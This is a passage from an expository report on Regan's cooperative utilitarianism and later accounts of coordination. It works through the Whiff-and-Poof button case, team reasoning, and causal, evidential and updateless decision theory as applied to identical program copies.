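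Having Whiff and Poof choose between whole theories instead does not help. If Poof is following act utilitarianism and not pushing, the result is the same whichever theory Whiff follows. The benefits of cooperative utilitarianism depend on requiring people to follow it, and act utilitarianism cannot require this when it makes no difference to the outcome. Regan also denies that his procedure is just a good method of finding the act that act utilitarianism requires, since the procedure does not track any independent standard of rightness.

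The first reader to comment on Chappell's post thought that act utilitarianism would be enough if Whiff and Poof could talk, since each would do best by proposing that they both push, and then pushing. Chappell replied that the proposal would be redundant, because it is already obvious that pushing is best, and that both could still hold back afterwards, as Regan had said of agreements. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested adding obligations for sets of agents, so that Whiff and Poof together ought to push even when neither individually ought to. Chappell objected that only individuals make decisions, and that Whiff and Poof could each still do what they individually ought to do and produce an outcome worth only 6.

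In his 1985 review of Regan's book, Sobel raised a more difficult version of the worry that the theory adds nothing. He thought that, for any agent in any situation, the acts that satisfy act utilitarianism are the same as the acts that agent could do in satisfying cooperative utilitarianism. He admitted that this would be hard to prove, but part of it follows from the individual guarantee, which ensures that Regan's theory never requires an act that act utilitarianism forbids. Sobel concluded that, if this is right, we cannot recommend Regan's theory on the ground that it solves coordination problems that cause difficulty for act utilitarianism. Other reviews of the book include those by L. W. Sumner, in *Utilitarianism Reformed* (1982), and David Copp, in the *Philosophical Review* (1983).

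This conclusion seems too strong. Sobel recognized that the theories still differ over which combinations of acts can result when everyone satisfies them. He imagined that a utilitarian God choosing a law for His subjects might prefer cooperative utilitarianism for this reason. He left open whether it would still be the better choice given the drawbacks of putting it into practice, and whether the answer should matter to us. It should matter at least to people deciding what to teach or adopt as a group, since they are choosing for many people. It matters less to an individual such as Whiff, who controls only one button and may already know what Poof will do.

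Another exchange followed when Chappell reposted *Co-operative Utilitarianism* on LessWrong, a discussion forum. One reader asked how people could systematically act as a procedure recommends without using it. Chappell replied that he did not expect them to. People might satisfy a theory only occasionally, but he found it surprising that those who satisfied an act-oriented theory on such an occasion could still do less good than was possible. The reader objected that this is a poor test for choosing a theory to live by, because other people respond to what they expect us to do, and they will not expect someone who merely happens to do the right thing to keep doing it. The reader concluded that we should judge a theory by the results for people who work out what it recommends and then do it.

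Chappell answered that he was asking a more theoretical question, about which moral theory best expresses the core idea of consequentialism. But he agreed that following a theory matters more than merely matching what it recommends, and said he had wanted to bring out this point in Regan's work. He added that following a theory need not mean following it consistently over time, since it would be enough for Whiff to know that Poof is using Regan's procedure just this once.

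Act utilitarianism also fails the reader's test, because Whiff and Poof can both apply the theory without error and get only 6. Regan's theory would find that test harder to pass than his own, since the results for people who follow a theory include the time they spend applying it and anything a telepath does in response.

Regan's last argument, which does not depend on adaptability, is that his theory gives the most natural account of how moral agents should regard one another. Act utilitarians treat other people's behaviour much as they treat the winds and the tides. Rule utilitarians can keep to their rules and leave the consequences to everyone else. Utilitarian generalizers think of themselves as members of a group, but they assume that everyone in the same position will cooperate. Regan thinks they should instead ask whose behaviour to take into account.

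Regan compares cooperators to a chorus. Competent singers who know their parts can make a decent sound while more or less ignoring one another, but to sing really well they have to listen, tune and breathe together. The comparison explains why cooperation involves more than each person doing the right act. It is less persuasive as an argument for a moral theory, because Regan's cooperators still have to find out who else is cooperating, whereas a chorus has usually assembled before it starts to sing.

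## Other accounts of what members of a group should do

*Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (Campbell and Torpman 2024) collects several recent papers on groups whose members each do what seems right. In one of them, *Having It Both Ways?*, Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen write that nobody else has adopted Regan's decision procedure. Many philosophers still agree with him that act utilitarianism misses something when neither Whiff nor Poof pushes his button. They disagree about whether the fault lies with the pair, the way each of them reasons, their attitudes, or the kinds of reason that act utilitarianism counts.

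### A pair can act wrongly when neither member does

In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft with a section on Regan's book, Parfit (1988) argued that act utilitarians need only a small addition to their theory. When Whiff asks what he should do, Poof's behaviour is part of the circumstances, but when they ask what they should do together, neither one's behaviour is. So if neither pushes, each acts rightly, because neither alone could have improved on 6, but the pair acts wrongly, because together they could have produced 10. Parfit thought that this one addition could replace the second half of Regan's book.

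Parfit argued that it is consistent to say that each member of a pair acts rightly while both together act wrongly, because only some properties carry over from members to groups. For example, people who are each old cannot be young together, but people who are each weak may be strong together. He also denied that the claim implies blame, since only individuals can deserve blame and the claim is about objective wrongness. He credited much of his thinking to Frank Jackson's *Group Morality* (1987), including the point that a pair can have an alternative that neither member has.

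If Whiff and Poof are both willing, the extended theory requires the pair to produce 10. If Poof is not going to push, Whiff ought not to push either, and the pair still acts wrongly, though Whiff cannot prevent this. The theory therefore keeps the individual guarantee. It has the universal guarantee only if we count the pair among those who must satisfy the theory, because Whiff and Poof can each satisfy it as individuals and still produce only 6.

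The pair's duty leaves open what each member should do. Chappell had objected to a similar proposal by Ord on the grounds that only individuals make decisions. Parfit agreed, and said his claim about the pair was not meant to guide anyone. He held that people should instead be guided by subjective rightness, which depends on what they have reason to believe. For an act utilitarian, the subjectively right act is the one with the highest expected value. Parfit argued that if Whiff and Poof know the values and know that they are both act utilitarians, each ought to predict that the other will aim for 10, because the single best outcome stands out. Each should therefore push. Egoists whose interests coincided would do the same, so Parfit saw no need for a special theory of cooperation.

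This is close to Mackie's argument that pushing is obvious, and it has the same gap. Parfit admitted that act utilitarianism does not directly require anyone to aim for the best outcome. The prediction depends on what people find obvious, and he accepted that it can fail. If a credible joker tells each of them that the other will not push, neither should push, and they get 6. Parfit blamed the joker, not the theory. He also argued that no other theory would do better on the whole in coordination problems, because people who ignored their evidence about others would lose more often than they gained. That argument counts against the best-pattern rule but not against Regan's theory, which does not have people ignore such evidence.

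Parfit also had a fallback argument. If it makes no sense to treat a group as a moral agent, then we cannot extend act utilitarianism to groups, but the theory's failure to say what "we" should do is not a defect. This argument is too hasty, because the universal guarantee concerns individuals who satisfy a theory and so makes sense whether or not groups have duties.

Other philosophers derive a group's duties from its members' duties, which gives each member something to do. Vuko Andrić, in another paper in Campbell and Torpman's collection, uses Gunnar Björnsson's classification to discuss four versions. Members might have to turn the group into an organized agent, reason from the group's point of view, be prepared to do their part if they are sufficiently certain that others will, or care enough about what is at stake. Andrić warns that such an account is circular if it describes the members'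 duties as duties to help the group do its duty. We could instead describe the joint act as the one with the best results. Andrić thinks this would cause difficulties for Kantians and rule consequentialists, but it suits a utilitarian, who already ranks outcomes by their value.

Members of a group can all fulfil the duty to be prepared and still fail to produce the best outcome. Whiff and Poof may each be prepared to push if sufficiently certain that the other will. If neither is sufficiently certain, neither has to push, and if neither does, they get 6.

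### Asking what we should do

Game theorists study the same difficulty in the Hi-Lo game, in which two players each choose "Hi" or "Lo". Each gets 5 if both choose Hi, 3 if both choose Lo, and nothing if they choose differently. Hi seems obviously right, but it is the better choice only for a player who expects the other to choose Hi, and the other's choice depends on a similar expectation. As in the button case, the combination in which both choose the worse option is also a Nash equilibrium.

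The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed theories of team reasoning, in which each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" A player who reasons this way compares the four combinations of choices, finds that both choosing Hi is best, and chooses Hi as their part in that combination. The player does not start by predicting the other's choice, so the reasoning avoids the circularity of each player's expectations depending on the other's.

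Two team reasoners in the button case both push and get 10. But if Poof is not a team reasoner and does not push, a team reasoner who simply does his part in the best combination pushes alone, and the result is 0. In this simple form, team reasoning matches the best-pattern rule and has only the universal guarantee.

Bacharach allowed for uncertainty about who reasons as a member of the team. His team reasoners choose the plan with the highest expected value, given the chance that some members will not follow it. Suppose that Whiff and Poof each reason as team members with probability *p*, independently of each other, and otherwise do not push. If team reasoners push, both push with probability *p*² and neither does with probability (1 − *p*)². The plan is therefore worth 10*p*² + 6(1 − *p*)², compared with 6 if team reasoners do not push. Pushing is the better plan only if *p* is greater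 than 3/4.

This is a reasonable way to handle risk, but it gives up both guarantees. If *p* is 0.8, the plan to push has an expected value of 6.64, so Whiff pushes, and gets 0 if Poof is not a team reasoner. If *p* is 0.7, the expected value is 5.44, so two team reasoners both hold back and get 6. Each could avoid these results by correctly identifying whether the other is a team reasoner, as Regan's theory requires. Sugden's version is closer to Regan's on this point. As Bykvist and Jensen describe it, people should be willing to cooperate with others who are willing, and may first seek assurance that they are.

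Bacharach used the idea to explain rational choice, and Anne Schwenkenbecher applies it to moral duties. As Campbell and Torpman summarize her distinction, a person reasoning in the "I-mode" looks for their individual best response, while a person reasoning in the "we-mode" starts from what the group can do. The two modes can lead to the same act, especially when every contribution is crucial, but she thinks the I-mode is often inadequate in cases such as voting and reducing carbon emissions. According to Andrić, she holds that members should identify the best solution to a problem they cannot solve individually and work out their own parts from it.

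If Whiff and Poof both do this, they push. If Poof does not, the result depends on what counts as a solution. If the solution is the plan worth 10, Whiff pushes alone. If the solution must take account of Poof's refusal, Whiff does not push, but we then need a way to decide whose refusals to take as given, which Regan's procedure provides.

A moral theory that requires team reasoning faces a further difficulty, because on Bacharach's account people do not choose to reason as members of a team. If Poof does not see the problem as one for both agents, telling Poof to do so may be like telling someone to find a joke funny. One could defend the requirement with Portmore's argument that we can control our attitudes by responding to reasons.

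### Predicting other people and relying on them

Portmore (2013), in *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, places theories on a spectrum by how they require an agent to treat other people. At one end is act utilitarianism as Regan understood it, where the agent predicts what everyone else will do, as if they were forces of nature, and chooses the best response. At the other end, the agent relies on everyone else to cooperate, as under the best-pattern rule.

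Portmore uses a one-person example to show what is wrong with prediction. You are driving behind a slow truck and will lose your job if you are late. The table gives the value of each combination of what your hands and foot do.

| | Change lanes | Stay in lane |
|---|---|---|
| **Accelerate** | 0 | −10 |
| **Do not accelerate** | −10 | −5 |

You are so frustrated that you intend to accelerate into the back of the truck. If you take it as given that your hands will keep the car in its lane, you ought not to accelerate. But your hands are as much under your control as your foot, so you should form a better intention and accelerate while changing lanes.

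Portmore gives a version of the button case in which relying on other people goes wrong. The agents are Coop and Uncoop, and a letter C appears on the forehead of anyone who wants everybody to cooperate. Coop will push only if he sees a C on Uncoop's forehead, and Uncoop will not push whatever anyone does. The best-pattern rule still requires Coop to push, which would produce a result of 0. Portmore compares this to fleeing a hurricane along a route that would be safe only if the hurricane took a different path. Uncoop could push if he had a different will, but this doesn't help Coop, just as it doesn't help someone fleeing the hurricane that the weather could have been different.

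Portmore therefore holds that we should rely on another act only when we can ensure that it happens, for instance by having the right attitudes. He thinks Regan's theory falls between the two extremes but is untenable, partly because it requires beliefs that some agents, such as an infant who can push a button, cannot form. In his replacement, attitude-consequentialism, an agent's most basic duty is to have attitudes that the agent has sufficient reason to have, including every attitude the agent has decisive reason to have. The agent must then perform whatever acts would follow from having those attitudes.

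On Portmore's theory, Uncoop has decisive reason to want cooperation because it would produce the most good. If he wanted it, the letter would appear and Coop would push, so Uncoop also ought to intend to push. Act utilitarianism instead takes Coop's refusal as given and requires Uncoop not to push, even though Coop refuses only because of Uncoop's attitude. Portmore's theory gives the better verdict, and if both agents satisfy it, they get 10. If Uncoop's refusal is fixed, the theory allows Coop not to push and so get 6.

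But this argument depends largely on the letter on the forehead. In Regan's case, neither agent can influence the other. Suppose that Whiff and Poof both want to cooperate but have no letters on their foreheads, and neither is going to push. Whiff's desire does not change what Poof does, so Whiff's best intention is still not to push, and the same is true of Poof. Both seem to satisfy attitude-consequentialism with a result of 6. If so, the theory has the individual guarantee, if we ignore any harm the attitudes themselves do, but it has the universal guarantee only where people's attitudes affect one another's choices.

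Felix Pinkert, in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (2015), also requires more than acts. Bykvist and Jensen group him with Portmore as proposing that agents form a disposition to cooperate. On their analysis, a successfully cooperative agent would push if the other pushed. If Whiff and Poof both have this disposition, they cannot both hold back without making a mistake, since either could have produced 10 by pushing. If Poof lacks it and does not push, Whiff can remain ready to cooperate without pushing, which produces 6. On this reading, the requirement makes one agent's behaviour depend on the other's, and so combines the two guarantees in the button case, provided that being ready to cooperate does not itself make the outcome worse.

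### Reasons to take part in good patterns

So far, Poof's ability to push has mattered to Whiff only when there was some prospect that Poof would push. Christopher Woodard argues in *What Pedro Could Do* that it can matter even when there is no such prospect. He starts from a story by Bernard Williams in which Pedro is about to shoot twenty innocent people but will let nineteen go if Jim shoots the other one. Jim has a strong reason to shoot, but he also seems to have a strong reason not to. Act utilitarianism accounts only for the reason to shoot, because Pedro will certainly kill all twenty if Jim refuses.

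Woodard suggests that the second reason comes from something Pedro could do, even though he won't. If Jim and Pedro both refrained from shooting, nobody would die. Jim's refusal is part of that pattern, and Woodard thinks that an act's being part of a good pattern can itself be a reason to do it. He calls such reasons pattern-based. They could also explain why people avoid complicity in a bad practice that will continue without them, and why it seems to matter that Jim faces Pedro and not a runaway trolley. A trolley has no will, so it couldn't respond differently in the sense that Pedro could.

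Woodard names Regan among those who accept the Willingness Requirement, which says that such reasons exist only when the other members of the group are willing to play their parts. Woodard rejects it in this paper, since Pedro is certainly unwilling. Rejecting it might seem to encourage recklessness. It might be better if everyone in Britain drove on the right, for example, but it would be crazy for one driver to start. Woodard answers that reasons, unlike obligations, can conflict, so Jim can have one reason based on what Pedro could do and another based on what Pedro would do, and he must weigh both.

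In the button case, Whiff always has a pattern-based reason to push. If Poof pushes, the consequences also give Whiff a reason to push. If Poof does not, they give Whiff a reason not to push, which is presumably stronger because pushing would lower the outcome's value from 6 to 0. Woodard's account is about reasons, so it has neither guarantee until we add a rule for weighing them. Regan's proof shows that if this rule only picks out acts, it must either permit an agent to push alone or permit both agents to hold back when neither pushes. Pattern-based reasons may explain why holding back is regrettable, but they cannot secure the best joint result without sometimes making things worse.

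Woodard may since have moved closer to Regan. *Taking Utilitarianism Seriously* (Woodard 2019) has a section called "Accepting the Willingness Requirement" in a chapter on two kinds of reasons, and Woodard says that comments by Alexander Dietz greatly influenced the book's claims. If pattern-based reasons do require willingness, Jim no longer has such a reason to refuse to shoot, and Whiff has none to push unless Poof is willing to push.

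### Whether a duty to cooperate is enough

Bykvist and Jensen question whether adding any such duty can reconcile what is best for each agent to do with what is best for all of them to do. They call the button case a moral Hi-Lo case. Such a case has at least two combinations of acts that no agent could improve on by acting differently alone. These combinations differ in value, and no other combination is better than the worst of them.

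They argue that such cases are common. After an earthquake, two rescuers who cannot communicate may have to choose between a building with several people trapped inside and one with a single person. Moving the rubble at either building takes both rescuers, so if they separate, they save nobody. Two neighbouring countries may each have to choose between building seawalls and moving people away from the coast. If only one country builds a wall, the water will go around it.

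Even a prisoner's dilemma can become a moral Hi-Lo case when the players care about the total payoff. Suppose each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The totals are 8, 6 and 5. Each player gets more for themselves by defecting, but if both aim for the highest total, they face the same problem as Whiff and Poof.

Bykvist and Jensen represent the theories of Regan, Portmore, Pinkert, Schwenkenbecher and others by letting each agent choose whether to take a cooperative stance, as well as whether to push. An agent who takes the stance would push if the other did. They object that this is a different problem from Regan's, because he stipulated that neither agent influences the other. Regan would deny that his theory needs any influence, since Whiff only has to be right about Poof. But the objection does apply to theories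 that need one agent's attitude to change the other's behaviour.

Bykvist and Jensen then argue that the added choice does not solve the problem. Suppose that Whiff and Poof both refuse the stance and neither pushes. If Whiff took the stance, it would not affect Poof, so the best result available to Whiff would still be 6, and the same is true of Poof. They conclude that both satisfy any theory with the individual guarantee, so no such theory can have the universal guarantee in every case.

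The conclusion does not follow from the definitions they take from Regan. The individual guarantee does not imply that anyone who does the best they can satisfies the theory. A theory can require the cooperative stance as well as the best act. Two agents who refuse the stance then fail to satisfy the theory, even though each has done the best thing available. As long as taking the stance has no bad effects of its own, requiring it never makes an agent produce a worse result. Bykvist and Jensen have shown that making cooperation an option is not enough if agents need only choose an option with the best results. Regan had made the same point about adding "follow cooperative utilitarianism" to an act utilitarian's list of options.

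One could also break the tie by treating cooperation as valuable in itself. If Poof is not going to push, it would then be better for Whiff to hold back and take the stance than to hold back without taking it. Bykvist and Jensen reply with a case in which Whiff acts first and holds back because Poof will not push whatever happens. Poof then takes the stance for its own sake but also holds back. Each has supposedly done the best thing available, even though neither pushed. But this case seems to conflict with their own definition of the stance. If Poof really takes the stance, Poof would have pushed if Whiff had, so Whiff made a mistake by holding back.

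Their argument about the time and energy needed to take the stance is stronger. Suppose this time and energy is worth 1 unit to the agent. If both push, the totals are as follows.

| | Poof takes the stance | Poof does not take it |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff takes the stance** | 8 | 9 |
| **Whiff does not take it** | 9 | 10 |

Two people who cooperate produce 8, but either could have raised the total to 9 by pushing without taking the cooperative stance. The total is highest when both push without cooperating. Giving cooperation value in itself helps only if that value is greater than the loss from cooperating. Regan's guarantee leaves out such losses, and once we count them, a duty to cooperate cannot have both guarantees. According to Bykvist and Jensen, a solution works only if everyone is persuaded to act together, and persuading people is likely to bring losses too.

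They think giving up the individual guarantee is no better, at least when a lot is at stake. If one rescuer has gone to the building with a single victim, the other should not go alone to the larger group, because everyone would then die. When acting alone would waste very little, they think it may be defensible to ask people to do their part anyway.

### The altruist's dilemma

Max Khan Hayward, in *Doing Our “Best”?* (2023), accepts that the two demands can conflict and argues that both express real utilitarian reasons. His example is a graduate called Henry who wants to do as much good as possible. Henry thinks political reform would help people most, but an advisory organization tells him that reform is unlikely to succeed unless many others work for it too, and that he would do more good by earning money and giving it to effective charities. Henry agrees, but then realizes that the same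 advice has persuaded many of his talented contemporaries, who together could have given reform a good chance.

An act utilitarian might say that the organization should have advised everyone to enter politics, since its advice affects many people at once. Hayward replies that Henry and the others are rational and would follow the advice only if it correctly stated their reasons. He argues that utilitarian reasons are the same for everyone, so if the organization ought to get Henry to enter politics, Henry must already have had most reason to do so. Advice can create a new reason when two options are equally good and people only need to settle on one, but here one joint outcome is better than the other.

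Treating other people's choices as coin tosses does not solve the problem either. It makes pushing the better bet in the original button case. But if there are a hundred graduates, reform needs the support of at least eighty, and each of the others is equally likely to choose politics or charity, the chance that Henry's support would decide the outcome is less than one in a billion. Unless reform would be worth vastly more than his donations, he should choose charity, and so should everyone else.

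Hayward considers whether each of them instead has a "team reason" to play a part in the best outcome they can produce together. If they all follow such reasons, they achieve reform, but if Henry does and too few others join him, he wastes his career. Choosing which kind of reason to follow is therefore another coordination problem of the same form. If everyone decides by predicting the others, nobody has a basis for expecting team reasoning and they all choose charity, whereas if everyone decides as a member of the team, they choose team reasoning and achieve reform. Any argument that one of these methods is the right one to use has to assume its own conclusion.

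Hayward concludes that there are two kinds of moral reason. In the button case, team reasons favour pushing, and the outcome is worth 10 if both agents follow them. If Poof predictably won't push, act-utilitarian reasons favour Whiff holding back, which produces an outcome worth 6. Team reasons have the universal guarantee, and act-utilitarian reasons have the individual guarantee, at least when Whiff's predictions are correct. Hayward thinks these reasons conflict because agents both respond to the world and shape it. Each agent's decision is one of the facts the other has to consider, so he thinks there is often no single truth about which option is best.

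Hayward's practical answer is to bring the two kinds of reason together. If people become reliable cooperators, each can predict that the others will take part, and act utilitarianism then favours taking part too. He thinks virtues such as solidarity can help, as can laws that punish people for departing from a good joint plan. In Henry's case, Hayward only tentatively prefers politics.

Hayward's argument is convincing about people who know nothing of one another except that they are rational altruists. It is less clear that the argument shows a permanent division in morality. If Henry could tell which of the other graduates were prepared to work for reform, he could do his part in the best plan for that group and treat everyone else's behaviour as given. This would be Regan's solution, and it would leave no conflict between the two kinds of reason. Hayward's dualism may therefore partly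 reflect Henry's ignorance of the other graduates.

John Horty found a related ambiguity about what makes an act right, using a formal logic of action in which the future is open. One definition holds fixed what other people turn out to do, as act utilitarianism does. The other compares Whiff's acts across everything Poof might do, and counts an act as wrong only if some alternative is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. Neither pushing nor holding back is wrong by this test, since each is better in one case and worse in the other.

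Both definitions have some appeal, but they conflict when one agent's best act depends on another's choice. The first has the individual guarantee, while the second has neither guarantee because it lets Whiff push alone. If it is not yet settled whether Poof will push, neither definition requires Whiff to push.

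## Identical copies that face the same choice

An act utilitarian might try to remove Whiff's uncertainty by arguing that Whiff's choice settles Poof's. Whiff knows that Poof is an act utilitarian. He reasons that if he pushes, act utilitarianism requires Poof to push, so Poof will push and they will get 10. If he doesn't push, it requires Poof not to push, so Poof won't and they will get 6. Whiff concludes that act utilitarianism requires him to push. Poof can reason the same way, so they both push and get the best result.

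Regan considered and rejected this defence, but he was thinking of human beings, who never match each other exactly. Two artificial agents can run the same program, and Whiff's argument looks much stronger when Poof is a copy of Whiff.

### Why Regan rejected the argument

The argument seems to rely on Whiff being able to bring about Poof's choice, although in the example neither can influence the other. Regan thought this reply was intuitively right but did not know how to prove it, so he gave a more formal argument about the word "if".

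A material conditional, "if A, then B", is true whenever A is false or B is true, even if A and B are unrelated. Suppose that neither agent pushes, and that Poof would not have pushed whatever Whiff did. "If Whiff pushes, Poof pushes" is then true as a material conditional, because Whiff does not push. "If Whiff does not push, Poof does not push" is also true. Yet Whiff was right not to push, since pushing would have produced 0. So Whiff's argument needs stronger conditionals, about what Poof would do if Whiff pushed and what Poof would do if Whiff did not.

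Whiff tries to derive these from the fact that Poof is an act utilitarian. If this means that Poof does his best to follow the theory, he may still fail to satisfy it. If it means that Poof satisfies the theory in the actual circumstances, it is also true of a Poof who would never push, as long as Whiff doesn't push either. Whiff needs to assume that Poof would satisfy act utilitarianism whatever Whiff did. Regan calls such an agent a perfect act utilitarian, and the button case does not include the assumption that Poof is one. We can ask what happens when everyone satisfies a theory without assuming that each person would still satisfy it if the others acted differently.

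A defender could add the assumption to the example, but Regan gave two reasons not to. First, people are fallible, and there has never been a perfect act utilitarian. The ideal implied by the theory requires only that everyone does satisfy it, not that anyone is certain to satisfy it in all circumstances. Second, if both agents were perfect act utilitarians, Whiff's single choice would both determine Poof's and be determined by it, which Regan found "very paradoxical".

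### Two agents that run one program

Regan's paradox does not arise if Whiff and Poof run the same deterministic program on the same input. The program and the input determine both choices, so the choices will be the same even though neither determines the other.

His point about fallibility also matters less here. Copies can match without being infallible, because a mistake in the program will show up in both of them. But since they can make mistakes, copies are not perfect act utilitarians. The two are easy to confuse in the button case, where a perfect act utilitarian would do whatever the other agent did. In the one-pusher case, the outcome is worth 4 if exactly one agent pushes, 3 if both do and 0 if neither does. A perfect act utilitarian would therefore do the opposite of what Whiff did, while a copy would still do the same. So if Whiff expects Poof, as his copy, to match him, it is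 because they share a program and not because of Poof's moral theory.

Whether act utilitarianism now requires Whiff to push depends on what would have happened if he had chosen differently. Suppose the program outputs "don't push". We can imagine Whiff pushing because of a fault in his machine, which would leave Poof's choice unchanged and produce 0. Or we can imagine the program outputting "push", in which case both would push and produce 10.

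The first reading fits Regan's definition of an agent's circumstances, which treats other people's behaviour as fixed unless the agent can influence it. Whiff's button sends no signal to Poof, so Poof's choice counts as fixed, and two copies that hold back still both satisfy act utilitarianism and get 6. The second reading rules out this result, but only by counting Poof's choice as a consequence of Whiff's. Appealing to the shared program therefore answers the charge of paradox but does not defend the version of act utilitarianism that Regan criticized.

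### What three decision theories recommend

Decision theories, which are accounts of how an agent should choose given its aims and beliefs, also differ in what they hold fixed. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* compares three of them. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers what an act would bring about and ignores whatever led it to choose that act. Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats the act as evidence and calculates the expected value of the outcome given that it performs the act. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on the LessWrong forum, the agent chooses a policy, which is a mapping from what it observes to what it does. It picks the policy with the highest expected value according to the beliefs it had before it observed anything.

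These theories treat the button case differently, even when Whiff knows that Poof is a copy.

- A causal decision theorist starts from some probability *q* that Poof will push. Pushing has an expected value of 10*q* and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − *q*), so Whiff pushes if *q* is greater than 3/8. Poof runs the same program and has the same estimate. If it is below 3/8, both hold back and get 6, which confirms their low expectations.
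- An evidential decision theorist expects 10 after pushing and 6 after not pushing, and so pushes. The match does not have to be certain. If Poof makes the same choice as Whiff with probability *r*, whichever choice that is, the expected values are 10*r* and 6*r*.
- An updateless decision theorist compares the policy of pushing, which produces 10 when both copies follow it, with the policy of not pushing, which produces 6.

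Evidential reasoning is more controversial in a prisoner's dilemma. According to LessWrong, it can favor cooperation there if the players' decisions are correlated enough, whereas cooperation is irrational under standard game theory. A causal decision theorist has less to object to in the button case, because pushing is the best response to a copy that pushes. Evidential and causal decision theory differ on how Whiff may come to expect that Poof will push.

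Dai had a broader motive for evaluating policies, because an agent that reconsiders after each observation may refuse to follow through on something it would earlier have wanted to commit to. In LessWrong's example, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat would only leave her worse off, so causal decision theory recommends letting it go. But if Bob rarely steals from people who carry out their threats, Alice may do better overall by being such a person, even if she occasionally has to hunt him down. Whiff and Poof face no threats, but they also benefit from evaluating policies instead of individual acts.

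### When copies should do different things

Matching helps in the button case because the best result requires both agents to do the same thing, but it hinders them in the one-pusher case. How well the copies can do in that second case depends on what they have besides the shared program.

| What the copies have | Best policy | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The same input and no way to randomize | Push | 3 |
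| The same input and separate sources of randomness | Push with probability 4/5 | 3.2 |
| Different labels | The first copy pushes and the second does not | 4 |

Copies with the same input and no randomness make the same choice, so they can produce only 3, if both push, or 0, if neither does. They should therefore push. But if both push, either could have raised the total to 4 by holding back alone. So they cannot both satisfy act utilitarianism as Regan understood it, although two different people easily could if only one of them pushed.

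Randomizing with the proportions worked out earlier raises the expected value to 3.2, but only if the two sources of randomness are independent. Computers often calculate random-looking numbers from a starting number called a seed. If both copies use the same seed, they get the same numbers and make the same choice. Pushing with probability *p* then has an expected value of 3*p*, which is at most 3.

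Labels solve the problem completely. They need not reflect who is better suited to pushing, so "Whiff" and "Poof" would do, provided that each copy can read its own name and knows both names. The copies must also know that their labels differ. If each copy tossed a coin to get its label, and the policy was to push on heads and hold back on tails, they would have the same label half the time and the expected value would be only 2.75.

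Causal reasoning can produce an especially bad result here. If Whiff thinks that Poof will push with probability *q*, pushing has an expected value of 4 − *q* and not pushing has an expected value of 4*q*. Whiff should therefore hold back if *q* is greater than 4/5. Poof has the same estimate of Whiff, so in that case both hold back and get 0. Evidential reasoning at least leads unlabelled copies to push and get 3. If the copies are labelled, it is less clear what one should infer about the other from its own choice, because the other has received a different input.

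### Dai's argument for choosing a whole policy

The first version of Dai's theory ran into this difficulty. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement of this version, UDT1, and of the improved one, UDT1.1. On receiving an input *X*, UDT1 calculates the expected value of each possible output *Y*:

EU<sub>X</sub>(*Y*) = Σ<sub>E</sub> *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) · *U*(*E*)

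*E* is a possible history of all the programs the agent cares about, including any that contain copies of it, and *U*(*E*) is the value of that history. *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that *E* would occur if the algorithm returned *Y* for input *X*. The algorithm returns the output with the highest expected value.

In 2010 Dai described a case that this method does not handle. A being called Omega tells an agent that it has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

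Suppose copy 1 considers choosing A. The value of A depends on what that choice implies about copy 2, which runs the same program on a different input. If it implies that copy 2 will also choose A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 will choose B, and each option is worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 will choose the opposite, each option is worth $20 in total. If it implies nothing, and copy 2 is equally likely to choose either, each option has an expected value of $10. The options are tied in every case. Copy 2 finds the same tie, so if the program breaks ties alphabetically, both copies choose A and get nothing.

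UDT1.1 sets the input aside at first. It calculates an expected value for each mapping *f* from inputs to outputs:

EU(*f*) = Σ<sub>E</sub> *M*(*f*, *E*) · *U*(*E*)

It then finds the best mapping and returns the output that mapping assigns to the input it received. Dai's example has four mappings.

| Output for copy 1 | Output for copy 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
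| B | B | $0 |

Two mappings are equally good, so the program still has to break a tie. Alphabetical order now works because the program applies it to whole mappings. Both copies select the mapping that assigns A to copy 1 and B to copy 2, and each then takes the option assigned to its number. The tie-break has to be part of the program they share, because if each copy chose between the two best mappings at random, they would select the same one half the time and could expect only $10.

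One could defend UDT1 by choosing a suitable function *M*. Suppose that, on input 1, *M* assigns certainty to copy 2 choosing B, and on input 2, it assigns certainty to copy 1 choosing A. The copies will then choose A and B, and both predictions will be correct. But the opposite predictions would also have been correct, so the programmer has to decide which pair to build in. *M* is supposed to be a general method for estimating what would happen. If the programmer adjusts it to suit one game, the coordination comes from the programmer and not from UDT1.

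UDT1 can also fail when there is no tie. In an example from LessWrong, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20. The experimenters also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Let *q* be the agent's probability that it would have chosen $20 after the other result. Choosing $20 is then worth 20*q*, and choosing $10 is worth 10(1 − *q*). UDT1 chooses each output separately, so it will take the $10 if *q* is less than 1/3, while UDT1.1 always takes the $20.

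This case has the same structure as the button case, but with monetary payoffs. The agent that sees heads and the agent that sees tails can each respond correctly to the other and still get the lower amount. Running the same program is therefore not enough to guarantee the higher amount once the inputs differ, even if the difference is irrelevant to the choice. Dai's repair compares the joint results directly, so it resolves both the inferior equilibrium and the tie.

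A drawback of the repair is that the number of mappings grows very quickly. With two options and thirty possible inputs, there are more than a billion. Neither version explains how to estimate *M*, and McAllister points out that Dai did not specify how this part of the theory works. An agent has to estimate what would follow if its program gave an output that it may never give, and according to LessWrong, nobody has yet properly formalized this kind of uncertainty about logic. These problems hardly matter for two copies with two buttons, where the table contains all the relevant facts, but they would matter a great deal for agents with many observations in a complicated world.

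### Cooperation when the group is already known

UDT1.1 closely resembles the later steps of cooperative utilitarianism. If Whiff and Poof know that they are copies with a common aim, they already know who the cooperators are. UDT1.1 then finds the best plan and looks up each copy's part in it. The comparison is this report's interpretation, since neither McAllister nor LessWrong mentions Regan.

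The two theories also treat outsiders alike. If A and B in the earlier three-person example are copies and know that C will refuse, their best policy is for both to choose Y, as Regan's theory also requires. They take C's refusal as given when they evaluate their policies.

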